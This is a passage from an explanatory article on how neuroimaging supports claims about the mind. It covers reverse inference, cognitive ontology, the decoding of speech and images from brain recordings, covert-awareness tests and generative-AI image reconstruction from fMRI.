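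Calzavarini and Cevolani treat reverse inference as inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's diagnosis of strep throat from a fever and white spots on the tonsils. They distinguish a strong version, in which researchers accept the best available explanation, from a weak version, in which they only select an explanation for further testing. In the strong version, researchers may accept a wrong explanation if all the candidates they considered are poor. In the weak version, the amygdala's response to Romney would have been a reasonable starting point for an experiment on anxiety, but the op-ed reported the anxiety as a finding.

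### Predicting without explaining

As Klein pointed out, an active region may only be receiving the result of a process that happens elsewhere. Its activity can still be a useful predictor of that process. Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, compares such regions to biomarkers in medicine, such as the form of haemoglobin that doctors measure to detect diabetes.

For some purposes, it is enough to predict an outcome without identifying the mental process behind it. Weiskopf cites a study in which brain activity in smokers who saw antismoking messages reportedly predicted how well the campaigns would work in the population. A political campaign could similarly test whether scans of swing voters predict votes, without deciding whether the voters felt anxious. Decoders, which use patterns across many voxels, are also built mainly to predict.

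### Is forward inference any safer?

Researchers have discussed the dangers of reverse inference for two decades but have mostly treated forward inference as straightforward. In the 2025 talk *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology*, Roskies argues that reverse inference is "overly maligned" and that forward inference is more problematic than researchers had recognised.

There is a good case for the first half of this claim. Psychologists routinely infer mental processes from observable signs, such as when they take a slow response as evidence of conflict. Poldrack himself notes that inferences from behaviour have the same limits as inferences from brain scans. People can also be slow because they are confused, tired or careful, so a psychologist also needs to know how specific slowness is to conflict.

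Forward inference is problematic because researchers have to know which mental process their task engages. They control what volunteers see and are told, but not what the volunteers do mentally. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) point out that tasks rarely isolate a single mental function, and subtracting a control task helps only if the two tasks differ solely in the function being studied.

The "place" region of the temporal cortex shows how this inference can go wrong. It got its name because it responds more to pictures of places than of faces. But Miller reports that later experiments by Roger Tootell's group suggested that neurons there respond preferentially to edges. Pictures of buildings and rooms contain many edges, so the name could be wrong even if the original observation was correct. By contrast, when the same group recorded from the monkey equivalent of a nearby face region, 97%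 of the neurons responded preferentially to faces.

Errors in forward inference carry over into reverse inference, because reverse inference applies Bayes' rule to the results of earlier experiments. Suppose a region is active in 60% of tasks that cause anxiety and 20% of tasks that don't, but half of the experiments labelled "anxiety" failed to make anyone anxious. A database of these experiments would then show activity in 40% of those labelled "anxiety", and the Bayes factor would appear to be 2 instead of 3. If the experiments used frightening faces, some of the activity attributed to anxiety might also be a response to faces.

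Roskies's complaint that the criticism has been one-sided is therefore reasonable. But the weakness of forward inference also undermines reverse inference, because it makes the probabilities in Bayes' rule less trustworthy.

### Do psychology's categories match the brain?

Roskies connects both inferences to the problem of cognitive ontology. A cognitive ontology is the set of mental states and processes that a theory assumes to exist, such as attention, working memory and fear. Many of these categories come from everyday language or from psychological theories older than brain imaging, and they may not match how the brain's functions are organized.

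In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston pointed out that naming a picture, reading braille and deciding whether two words rhyme can activate the same brain region. The region may do several unrelated jobs, or it may do one job that all three tasks need and that psychologists have not named.

A poor category can make a selective region look unselective. Suppose that a region puts things in order, and is active in 90% of tasks that require ordering and 5% of tasks that don't. Ordering is necessary in 60% of language tasks and 20% of other tasks. The region will then be active in

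- 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56% of language tasks
- 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22% of other tasks

The Bayes factor for language is about 2.5, close to what Poldrack found for Broca's area, but the Bayes factor for ordering is 18. This shows that a low Bayes factor may be due to the category chosen, though it doesn't show that Broca's area puts things in order.

When Poldrack made his calculation, BrainMap sorted studies of cognition under broad headings such as attention, language, memory, music and reasoning. He called for a detailed shared list of mental processes, modelled on the Gene Ontology that geneticists use, and later helped to build one called the Cognitive Atlas. Some researchers want to go further and derive new categories from brain data. One risk is that they can always make a category fit by making it vaguer. For example, "processing information" describes every region, so it can't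 be used to tell regions apart.

The existing categories do have some relation to brain activity, however. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* (2022) describes models that predict brain activity from experts' judgements about which mental processes a task engages. The models predicted activation maps for tasks they had not been trained on, and in some cases accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could have explained. A different set of categories might still have predicted the maps as well or better.

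A category can also be useful without having a brain region of its own. A tennis forehand is a real action that people can practise and improve, but it draws on vision, balance, timing and much else, and nobody expects to find a brain area for it. In *The mirage of big-data phrenology*, De Brigard and Gessell doubt that larger databases will ever produce a one-to-one match between mental processes and brain regions. According to *How to build a cognitive ontology*, some philosophers also doubt that brain mechanisms can settle which categories are right. On this view, the boundaries between mechanisms depend partly on what researchers are trying to explain.

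### Coltheart's challenge

The psychologist Max Coltheart raised a more basic doubt in 2006, when he claimed that no imaging study so far had helped to decide between competing psychological theories. He challenged imaging researchers to find a counterexample. This required one theory that predicted a certain pattern of imaging data, another that predicted its absence, and a study that gave good reason, though not necessarily proof, to favour one of them. Elsewhere he compared the mind to software, and argued that we learn nothing serious about a computer's programs by knowing its hardware.

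Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, examines a proposed example from Carlo Umiltà. People can direct their attention deliberately, as when they search a crowd for a friend, or a sudden flash can capture it. Psychologists can ask whether one cognitive system controls both kinds of attention or each has its own. Umiltà argued that imaging supports separate systems because it had found different brain networks for the two.

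Coltheart replied that these were theories about the brain, because Umiltà could have written "brain system" instead of "cognitive system" without changing anything else in his paper. Roskies compares this to arguing that a statement about whales is really about octopuses because one could swap the words. She also objects that Coltheart made his challenge impossible to meet. He required theories that mention only mental functions, inputs and behaviour, and no such theory can predict a location in the brain by itself.

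To make the challenge fair, Roskies adds a bridge principle, an assumption that links psychology to the brain. It holds that activity in different structures is evidence of different functions, and activity in the same structures is evidence of the same function. Suppose a study would find different networks 80% of the time if deliberate and captured attention used separate systems, and 40% of the time if they shared one. Finding different networks would then favour separate systems by 2 to 1, raising a prior probability of 50% to 67%. This evidence is weak but meets Coltheart's standard.

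The result depends heavily on the 40%. Someone who thinks the brain often performs the same function in several places would choose a higher figure, and at 80% the study would be no evidence at all. The primary visual cortex is a clear example of such duplication, with many small units that seem to do the same computation for different parts of the visual field. Roskies thinks duplication is less likely for the functions that interest psychologists, but she calls its extent an open question. Her better argument against the comparison with software is that damage to one part of the brain often disrupts a specific ability and spares others, which would be surprising if function and location were unrelated.

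Coltheart also objected to another candidate, a study of working memory for words and locations. It favoured separate systems, but he said that nobody had defended a single system. Theories of reasoning may offer a better test. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* describes an fMRI experiment on two theories that both had supporters. According to one, people have a separate mechanism for reasoning about content, which should use language regions in the left hemisphere. According to the other, people reason with mental models whose structure resembles what they represent, and early versions of this theory pointed to visual and spatial processing. Here the psychologists themselves had linked the theories to the brain.

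Many theories do not specify how cognition relates to the brain. Page argues in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* that imaging often measures something about which cognitive theories make no necessary predictions. By 2013, Coltheart's own position was close to the revised challenge. He wrote in *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* that researchers must add explicit proposals about this relationship before imaging can test a theory. Imaging can therefore help decide between psychological theories, but the conclusion is no more secure than the proposal that connects them to the brain.

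### Do thoughts belong to brain regions?

The neuroscientist Max Bennett (who had no part in the salmon study) and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that it makes sense to say that a person thinks, decides or feels afraid, but not that a brain or part of a brain does. They say many neuroscientists make this mistake, which they call the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. It is like saying that a cog tells the time, when only the whole clock does.

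Burock (2009), in *Over-Interpreting Functional Neuroimages*, makes a similar complaint about research on face recognition, focusing on the work of Nancy Kanwisher, whose rigour he praises. Kanwisher defines visual recognition partly as matching a description of an object to a stored representation, and writes of a patch of cortex that performs face perception. Burock replies that people match and perceive, while neurons maintain voltages and fire. He accepts such language as metaphor but objects to its use in researchers' definitions of what they study.

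One reply is that scientists often extend ordinary words without confusing anyone. When engineers say that a computer has a memory, people understand that it stores data. Similarly, when a neuroscientist says that a region recognises faces, this can mean that the region responds more to faces than to other objects and that people recognise faces less well without it. Both claims can be tested, and neither implies that the region recognises faces as a person does.

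The extended word can still hide a gap in the evidence. As Burock points out, an fMRI experiment supports only the claim that the region responds to faces. Someone who lacked the response might still recognise faces normally. To show that recognition depends on the region, researchers need other evidence, such as the effects of damage to it or of temporarily disrupting its activity with a magnetic field.

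Reverse inference does not have to commit the fallacy. "The amygdala was active, so this voter was probably anxious" is worded correctly, since it attributes anxiety to the voter rather than to the amygdala. The evidence for the inference may still be weak because the amygdala responds to so many things.

Bennett and Hacker's emphasis on the whole person is more relevant to the op-ed's claim about Thompson. Researchers linked certain regions to empathy by studying people whose words, behaviour or circumstances suggested that they felt it. If voters' scans suggest empathy and their answers do not, the scans aren't automatically more reliable, because interpreting them depends on the same kind of evidence as the answers. People sometimes hide or misjudge their feelings, but to show that these voters had done so, Iacoboni and his colleagues would have needed further evidence, such as how the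 voters behaved towards Thompson or whether they later voted for him.

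## Decoding content from patterns of brain activity

Researchers who build a decoder can check its output because they know what each volunteer was looking at or listening to, whereas Iacoboni's team could not check whether the voters felt what their scans supposedly revealed. Decoding results are the best evidence that brain recordings contain information about what people perceive, imagine or intend to say.

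### How to train and score a decoder

Suppose researchers want to tell from a scan whether someone is looking at a face or a house. They scan a volunteer during 200 trials and label each trial with the picture on the screen. They set 50 trials aside and train a decoder on the other 150.

Researchers often use a linear classifier, which multiplies each voxel's value by a positive or negative weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the classifier labels the trial "face", and otherwise "house". A support vector machine is a popular kind of linear classifier that uses the weights that leave the widest gap between the two sets of trials. As Weiskopf explains, researchers then freeze the weights and count how many of the unseen trials the classifier labels correctly.

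The test trials must be new because a classifier with 10,000 voxels and 150 trials can find weights that fit its training data perfectly, even if the data are pure noise. They must also be independent of the training trials. The scanner's signal drifts slowly, so two scans taken moments apart resemble each other whatever the person saw. If both scans show the response to a face, and one is used for training and the other for testing, the classifier can label the test scan correctly from the drift alone. Researchers usually avoid this by holding out whole scanner runs for testing.

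The last step is to compare the score with chance. Guessing gets 50% right on average when there are two equally common answers. A score of 60% means little after 20 test trials, since a guesser does at least that well 25% of the time. After 200 test trials, a guesser scores 60% or more only about 0.3% of the time. Researchers can also run a permutation test, retraining the decoder many times with shuffled labels.

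An encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting each voxel's value from features of the stimulus, such as the edges in a photograph. To identify a photograph, researchers predict the brain activity for every candidate and choose the one whose prediction best matches the scan. *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model* points out that an encoding model can be tested on any picture, while a classifier trained on faces and houses cannot tell an animal from a tree.

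### Eight categories, then a thousand photographs

Pattern decoding with fMRI grew rapidly after Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, scanned six people as they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images. The researchers split each person's data into two halves and checked whether the pattern for, say, chairs in one half resembled the pattern for chairs in the other half more than the pattern for shoes. It did in 96% of such comparisons, where chance is 50%.

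They repeated the analysis without the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories, and accuracy was still 94%. Even within the small region that responded most to faces, the pattern identified the category in 83% of comparisons. A conventional map would have labelled this region "faces" and left out its information about other categories.

Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, went beyond fixed categories. Two of the researchers viewed 1,750 photographs in the scanner. For each voxel in the early visual cortex, the team estimated the part of the picture, the edge orientation and the fineness of detail it responded to. The two then viewed 120 new photographs, and the team used the resulting encoding model to try to identify which one produced each scan.

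The method picked the right photograph from 120 candidates 92% of the time for one person and 72% for the other, where guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, it was still right 82% of the time for the first person. These figures come from averaging brain activity over 13 viewings of each photograph. From a single viewing, the scores with 120 candidates were 51% and 32%. The wrong picks tended to look like the right photograph, which suggests that the method was detecting real visual features.

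### The same decoder can score 90% or 9%

Scores from different experiments are hard to compare because they depend on the number of candidates. Suppose that a decoder gives each candidate a score for how well it matches the scan, and picks the highest. The scores of wrong candidates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The right candidate's score has the same standard deviation but a higher mean, d. With two candidates, the chance of a correct answer is

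Φ(d ÷ √2)

so a decoder that is right 90% of the time has a d of about 1.81. With N candidates, the right one must beat all N − 1 others, and the chance becomes

∫ φ(x − d) × Φ(x)^(N − 1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The same decoder then gets these results:

| Number of candidates | Correct | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
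| 100 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% |

A headline could truthfully report that the decoder was right 90% of the time or that it was wrong 91% of the time. The accuracy in the last row is about 90 times what chance would give, so even a low score can be strong evidence that the scan contains information.

By the same formula, Kay's weakest result, 32% accuracy from a single viewing with 120 candidates, corresponds to about 93% with two candidates. The formula assumes that the candidates' scores are independent. Accuracy also depends on which candidates are chosen, because similar ones are harder to tell apart.

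### Decoding a story from fMRI

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, used a language model to generate candidate text, because nobody can list every sentence that a person might hear. Three volunteers each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and the researchers fitted an encoding model that predicted brain activity from the meaning of the words. To decode a new story, the language model generated possible continuations of the text, the encoding model predicted the brain's response to each, and the decoder kept those that best matched the scan.

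The decoded text ranged from close paraphrase to invention. In the test story, a woman jumps out of a car and says that she was crying and had no shoes and no wallet. For one volunteer, the decoded text has someone crying in a car without a purse or money for petrol. For another, it is a remark about having a girlfriend. Later the woman meets someone who washes dogs and wants to be a vet. All three decoded versions of this part mention engineering or computers instead of animals.

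The researchers compared the decoded text with text that the language model wrote without any brain data. For 72% to 82% of the time points in the story, the decoded text was closer in meaning to the original than expected by chance. The language model supplied the fluent sentences, but it cannot explain this result alone. The decoder also recovered some of the meaning when volunteers silently told themselves a short story or watched a film without sound.

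The volunteer's cooperation mattered both in training the decoder and in using it. A decoder trained on other people's scans did little better than chance. Even one trained on the volunteer's own scans did much worse when the volunteer silently named animals or made up a different story while listening. The team did not publish the data from the resistance experiment, because someone might use them to find a way around such resistance.

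Huth and Tang (2025), in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, have since weakened the first of these protections. They trained decoders on some people and adapted them to a new person by comparing how everyone's brains responded to the same material. This worked to some extent even when the material was films without language. The new person still had to lie in the scanner and watch, but no longer had to listen to hours of stories.

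### Speech decoding without surgery

fMRI is too slow to follow individual words, so most researchers who want to decode speech without surgery use MEG or EEG. d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, trained a system on 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words. It could decode some words that were not in its training data. MEG worked better than EEG, and reading was easier to decode than listening.

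Researchers now have much more MEG data. *LibriBrain100* (2026) presents about 100 hours of recordings of people listening to speech. In its main word test, which *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) describes, the system receives the exact start time of a word and ranks 50 candidates. In another test, a prediction counts as correct if the right word is among the ten best guesses from the full vocabulary. Both tests are reasonable measures of progress, but neither requires the system to transcribe speech.

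Transcription is usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original. According to *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), the best reported rate for decoding speech without surgery is still 88%. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study that used ten hours of MEG per person to reconstruct heard sentences and got 65.8% of the characters wrong.

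Typing is easier to decode. In *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgically implanted chips*, Dolan (2026) describes Brain2Qwerty, a system that Meta's researchers trained on the brain activity of skilled typists. They each read and memorised a short Spanish sentence, then typed it without seeing the letters on a screen. With MEG, the system got 29% of the characters wrong on average, and 18% for the best participant.

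Brain2Qwerty decodes sentences as people type them, not sentences they merely have in mind. The system analysed half a second of brain activity around each key press, and a language model then turned its predictions into plausible Spanish. The experiment shows that MEG can pick up the brain activity involved in typing well enough to recover most of a sentence, but a paralysed person could not use the same set-up.

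### Speech decoding with implants

Electrodes implanted in the brain give much better results because they record the firing of nearby neurons. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* (2026) describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. When he tried to say words shown on a screen, the system, which had a vocabulary of 125,000 words, got more than 99% of them right. His everyday speech had no script to check against, so he rated the system's sentences himself and marked 92% as at least mostly correct.

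He was attempting to speak, so the implant picked up commands for movements that his muscles could no longer make properly. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether similar implants can decode words that a person only imagines saying. Inner speech produced patterns in the motor cortex much like those of attempted speech, but weaker. Three people with severe speech impairments imagined saying sentences, and a system decoded them in real time.

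| Recording | What the person was doing | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| MEG | Listening to speech | 88% of words at best |
| MEG | Typing a memorised sentence | 29% of characters on average |
| Implant | Attempting to say words on a screen | Less than 1% of words |
| Implant | Imagining sentences, 50-word vocabulary | 14% to 33% of words |
| Implant | Imagining sentences, 125,000-word vocabulary | 26% to 54% of words |

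Kunz's team also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. In one task, two participants counted shapes of a certain colour on a screen. A decoder trained on instructed inner speech produced numbers that tended to rise as the counting went on. The researchers had made the language model treat every number separately, so the rising sequence could not have come from the model alone and is good evidence that the decoder was picking up private counting.

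Free thought was much harder to decode. The researchers asked participants to think about, for example, a favourite film quotation. The system produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but the sentences were mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The team did not publish the sentences because it could not tell how well they represented the participants' thoughts.

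An implant could decode inner speech by accident, and users may not want a computer to say everything they think. The team found a signal that distinguishes attempted from imagined speech, and trained a decoder of attempted speech to ignore imagined speech. For people who prefer to communicate by inner speech, the team tested a system that starts decoding only after the user thinks of a keyword.

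### Where the labels come from

A decoder learns what a brain pattern means from labelled examples. Researchers can be sure of the label when it is a photograph on a screen, but when it is something a person imagined, they have to rely on the instructions they gave or on the person's report. The decoder therefore gives no more direct access to the person's mind than the researchers had when they made the labels.

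In 2013, Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues repeatedly woke three volunteers in a scanner and asked what they had been seeing. About 60% of the time, decoders trained on scans of people looking at pictures correctly identified which of two kinds of object a report mentioned. The researchers could score the decoders only against what the dreamers said, so if a volunteer misremembered a dream, a correct answer would have counted as a mistake.

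Despite this dependence, a decoder can become more accurate than a single report. Suppose people mislabel 10% of their experiences at random when choosing between two answers. A decoder trained on thousands of reports could average out these mistakes and always give the right answer, though it would score only 90% when researchers tested it against the reports. It could not average out consistent mistakes. If everyone in a study called their boredom "calm", the decoder would learn to do so too.

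Researchers can also check decoded content without asking the person for a report. In the counting task, Kunz and colleagues predicted from how the task worked that the numbers would rise. Such checks are possible only when a task limits what the person is likely to be thinking.

### When the decoder picks up something else

A decoder can succeed by using any feature that correlates with the label. If an experiment's pictures of faces are brighter than its pictures of houses, the decoder may be detecting brightness. Haxby and colleagues checked for this with an earlier set of scans, in which people had looked at both photographs and line drawings. The patterns for photographs of faces, houses and chairs matched those for drawings of the same things in 96% of comparisons, so the result did not depend on brightness or other features specific to photographs.

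Early visual cortex is laid out roughly like a map of what the eye sees, so Kay's encoding model might have needed only the position of bright and dark areas. To test this, the team built a simpler model that used position alone. By extrapolation, the simpler model's accuracy would fall to 10% with about 126,000 candidate photographs, while the full model's would fall that far only with about three billion. The information about edges and fine detail therefore contributed a lot to the full model's accuracy.

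In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong used fMRI to decode the orientation of striped patterns from activity in the visual cortex. When they showed people two overlapping patterns, the decoder could tell which one a person was paying attention to. But neurons that prefer the same orientation form clusters much smaller than a voxel, so it was unclear how fMRI could detect them. In *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (2025), Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa acknowledge that researchers have replicated the result but still debate where the information comes from.

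*Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* describes a single decoder that works for both pictures and words. This might mean that the brain represents the idea of a dog the same way whether a person sees a dog or reads about one. A reviewer of the study points out that people may picture a dog when they read the word, or silently name it when they see the picture. The decoder could then be detecting mental images or inner speech instead of an abstract idea.

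Language models add another risk because they can produce plausible text with little information from the brain. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) describes the decoding of unrestricted text from EEG as disputed for this reason. Some studies used teacher forcing during testing, giving the system the correct previous words before it predicted the next one. In 2024, Hyejeong Jo and colleagues replaced the EEG data with random noise and found that such systems could score about as well. This null test is as informative as the dead salmon scan, and anyone who claims to decode text from brain activity can run it.

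### Information the brain may not use

Even when a decoder has found the right information, this shows only that the information is present in a brain region, not that the brain uses it there. For example, a computer could work out whose face a person was looking at from a good enough recording of the retina, since everything the person sees passes through it. But the retina does not recognise faces.

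Haxby's team found information about several categories in every part of the cortex it examined, and concluded that the brain represents faces and objects in overlapping patterns. Yet some people with brain damage lose the ability to recognise faces but can still recognise most other things. Haxby and colleagues left open how to explain this. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell analysed patterns from a computer model of object recognition and got results consistent both with Haxby's study and with another that contradicted it. Successful decoding may therefore fit more than one theory of how the cortex works.

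One way to look for signs that the brain uses the information decoded from it is to compare correct answers with mistakes. In 2007, Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher had people categorise objects that appeared only briefly. Both the early visual cortex and a later region, the lateral occipital complex, contained information about the category, but the pattern was stronger for correct answers only in the later region. This suggests that the brain uses the pattern in that region to decide, though the pattern could also be a result of recognising the object.

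Interfering with a region is a better test. In 2009, David Pitcher and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt three neighbouring areas of the visual cortex. Disrupting an area that responds to faces made people worse at telling faces apart, but not objects or bodies. Disrupting the second area made them worse only with objects, and disrupting the third only with bodies. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a current through electrodes on a face-responsive region in an epilepsy patient, who said that the face of the doctor in front of him had changed into someone else's.

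These experiments show that face-responsive regions contribute to seeing faces, but a pulse or current affects everything in the area at once, so the results do not show that the brain uses the exact pattern that a decoder uses. That limit does not matter for a device like the implant used by the man with ALS, which only has to predict the right words.

### Tennis in the scanner

Some of the strongest evidence about hidden mental states comes from experiments that need hardly any decoding. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been unresponsive since a traffic accident about five months earlier. Doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state, in which patients are sometimes awake but show no sign of awareness. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking through her house at others.

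When the researchers mentioned tennis, activity rose in the woman's supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. When they mentioned her house, it rose in regions involved in navigation. The researchers could not distinguish her responses from those of healthy volunteers. They concluded that she understood the instructions and chose to follow them, and was therefore aware.

Activity in the supplementary motor area alone would be weak evidence that she was imagining tennis, for the same reasons that most reverse inferences are weak, but the experiment's design made it much stronger. The researchers decided when she should imagine each thing, so a random change in brain activity was unlikely to match their schedule. They also used two tasks that they expected to produce different patterns, which ruled out a general response to being spoken to.

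Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically. Owen's team replied that the activity lasted the full 30 seconds until they told the patient to rest, whereas automatic responses to words fade quickly. Healthy volunteers who heard the same words without being told to imagine anything did not show the pattern. An automatic response is hard to rule out completely, but it would have to be long-lasting and specific to each instruction.

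In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues used the test to communicate with a patient. Five of their 54 patients with severe brain injuries could change their brain activity on request. One of the five answered yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining tennis for one answer and his house for the other. He answered five of six questions correctly, and the scan showed no clear response to the sixth. The chance of guessing all five correctly is 1 in 32.

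The largest study so far, by Yelena Bodien and colleagues in 2024, combined data from six centres. Of 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) followed instructions in an fMRI or EEG test. This condition is called cognitive motor dissociation. The patients had reached specialist centres, so the proportion among all unresponsive patients may differ.

The same study shows why a negative result is much harder to interpret. Another 112 patients could visibly follow commands, but only 43 of them (38%) passed the fMRI or EEG test. A doctor who relied on the test alone could have judged the other 62% unaware. A patient may fail because of deafness, tiredness, trouble keeping an image in mind or a poor recording.

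A second kind of test can help when a patient cannot keep up an imagery task. *Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG during natural language listening* describes two unresponsive adolescents whose EEG had already shown that they were trying to move on request. While they listened to natural speech, their brain activity also followed the meaning of the words, with a response about 400 milliseconds after each word, as in healthy adults. This is further evidence that they were processing the meaning of the speech, though it does not reveal what they thought about it.

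## Images reconstructed from brain activity with generative AI

The language decoder that Tang's group built needed a language model to produce fluent sentences. Systems that reconstruct pictures from brain scans now use image generators in a similar way, and the results can look like photographs. But a generator can make a realistic picture from almost no information about what the person saw, so judging a reconstruction requires knowing how much of it depended on the scan.

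### From scan to description to picture

The first reconstructions did not use generative AI. In 2008, Yoichi Miyawaki and colleagues scanned people as they looked at grids of 10 by 10 squares, each either on or off. Kamitani and colleagues explain that Miyawaki's team trained separate decoders for small patches of the grid and combined their outputs. The system was trained on 440 random patterns out of 2^100 possible ones. It could then reconstruct letters and shapes that were not among the 440, so it cannot have been selecting from a list of its training patterns.

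Photographs vary in far more ways than grids, and researchers usually reconstruct them in two stages. First, a decoder uses the voxel values to predict a compact description of the picture, made up of the numbers that an AI model would compute from the picture itself. Many systems use numbers from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, which assigns similar numbers to pictures with similar content.

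Second, a generator turns the description into a picture. Most recent systems use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the description. Researchers train the decoder on brain scans but usually use a ready-made generator. Training on a huge number of images has already shaped how the generator tends to depict cats, kitchens and beaches. These tendencies, called the generative prior, influence the picture regardless of the brain data.

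### A cat on a sofa

The division of labour is easiest to see in a system called PRISM, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the Brain*, describe. Its decoder produces only text, listing the main objects, a short description of each, its location from a fixed set of options, and the background. A diffusion model then draws the picture from this text. Suppose that the decoded text mentions a grey striped cat on the left, sitting on a sofa in a living room. The details of the picture then come from two places:

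| Detail in the picture | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| There is a cat | Brain data |
| The cat is grey and striped | Brain data |
| It sits on a sofa, on the left | Brain data, but only roughly |
| The exact pattern of the stripes | Generator |
| The shape of the eyes and ears | Generator |
| The folds in the sofa and the light from the window | Generator |

The decoder can get the first three details wrong. Huang and colleagues mention that earlier systems could turn a grey, tiger-striped cat into a tiger. The details the generator adds can be right, since most cats have similar eyes, but the exact stripes will almost certainly be wrong. A viewer can't tell which details came from the decoder and which from the generator, because the generator draws them all equally sharply.

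PRISM nevertheless did better than earlier systems, with up to 6% less error on a measure of visual similarity. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take its success as a sign that a reconstruction's spatial structure may come from the generative prior instead of the brain.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, to show that processing recorded brain data can preserve or lose information about what the person saw, but cannot create any. If the person saw a photograph of a cat, a generator may still bring the reconstruction closer to the photograph by drawing plausible eyes. But it would draw plausible eyes for any cat, so they are not evidence of what this cat's eyes looked like.

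### How Brain-IT works

Beliy and colleagues presented Brain-IT in April 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The Weizmann team's paper uses scans from a public collection, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), although Jeffay describes the team showing pictures to people in a scanner. For the NSD, eight people each spent about 40 hours in the scanner. Each person viewed about 9,000 photographs that no one else saw and 1,000 that all eight saw. The team used the unshared photographs for training and the shared ones for testing. Its main scores are averages for four of the eight people, the same four that earlier studies had used.

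Brain-IT sorts the roughly 40,000 voxels from each brain into 128 groups whose members respond to pictures in similar ways, and it uses the same groups for everyone. It then predicts two descriptions of the photograph from the groups' activity, one of the content and one of the outlines, colours and layout. Software turns the second description into a coarse picture of 112 by 112 pixels. The diffusion model starts from a noisy version of this picture instead of pure noise, guided by the description of the content.

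Forty hours of scanning per person is still little data for training such a system. Beliy and colleagues therefore added about 120,000 photographs that nobody had looked at in the scanner and used an encoding model to predict the brain's responses to them. This improved most of the scores slightly.

The paper also reports what each branch achieves alone:

| Version of the system | Correlation with the original's pixels | Right picture chosen from two |
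|---|---|---|
| Coarse picture only | 0.44 | 86% |
| Description of content only | 0.34 | 95% |
| Both combined | 0.39 | 96% |

For the last column, software uses CLIP's numbers to check whether the reconstruction is more similar to the original or to another test photograph. The content is much easier to identify in the combined system's reconstruction than in the coarse picture, but the generator's realism makes the pixels match the original less well.

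Brain-IT then passes the picture through another ready-made diffusion model, which smooths textures and corrects details such as a cat's eyes. The correction makes the cat look more natural, but it relies on what the model learned from other images of cats.

### Brain-IT's scores and mistakes

Several earlier systems also score above 90% on the choice between two pictures. Beliy and colleagues warn that such scores make the problem look closer to being solved than it is. They also tested Brain-IT on a choice among 1,000 pictures, using one participant's scans. The right picture was the closest match to Brain-IT's reconstruction 39% of the time, compared with 23% to 26% for three earlier systems. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time.

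Some reconstructions fail because Brain-IT predicts the content fairly well but gets the layout wrong, or the reverse. The team acknowledges that the images are sometimes inaccurate in meaning and fine detail, and says the limits of fMRI may be partly responsible.

To adapt Brain-IT to a new person, the team adjusts only the numbers in the trained system that describe how each of that person's voxels responds. With one hour of scans from the new person, it chose the correct one of two pictures 93% of the time. An earlier system, MindEye2, needed 40 hours to get the same score. For one participant, 15 minutes of scanning, or 450 brain responses, gave recognisable results. Brain-IT's results depend on earlier training on many hours of other people's scans.

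Brain-IT wasn't the first system to work with only one hour of scans from a new person. Michal Irani told Jeffay that every other model needs dozens of hours, but her team's paper compares Brain-IT with two earlier systems that also used one hour. Those systems scored 79% and 84%, and Brain-IT did clearly better.

### Convincing pictures from scrambled scans

The most detailed outside assessment of this kind of system predates Brain-IT. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two systems from 2023 that had produced realistic pictures from NSD scans, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and the other, Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen. It largely reproduced their results, although Takagi and Nishimoto's system did slightly worse than in the original paper.

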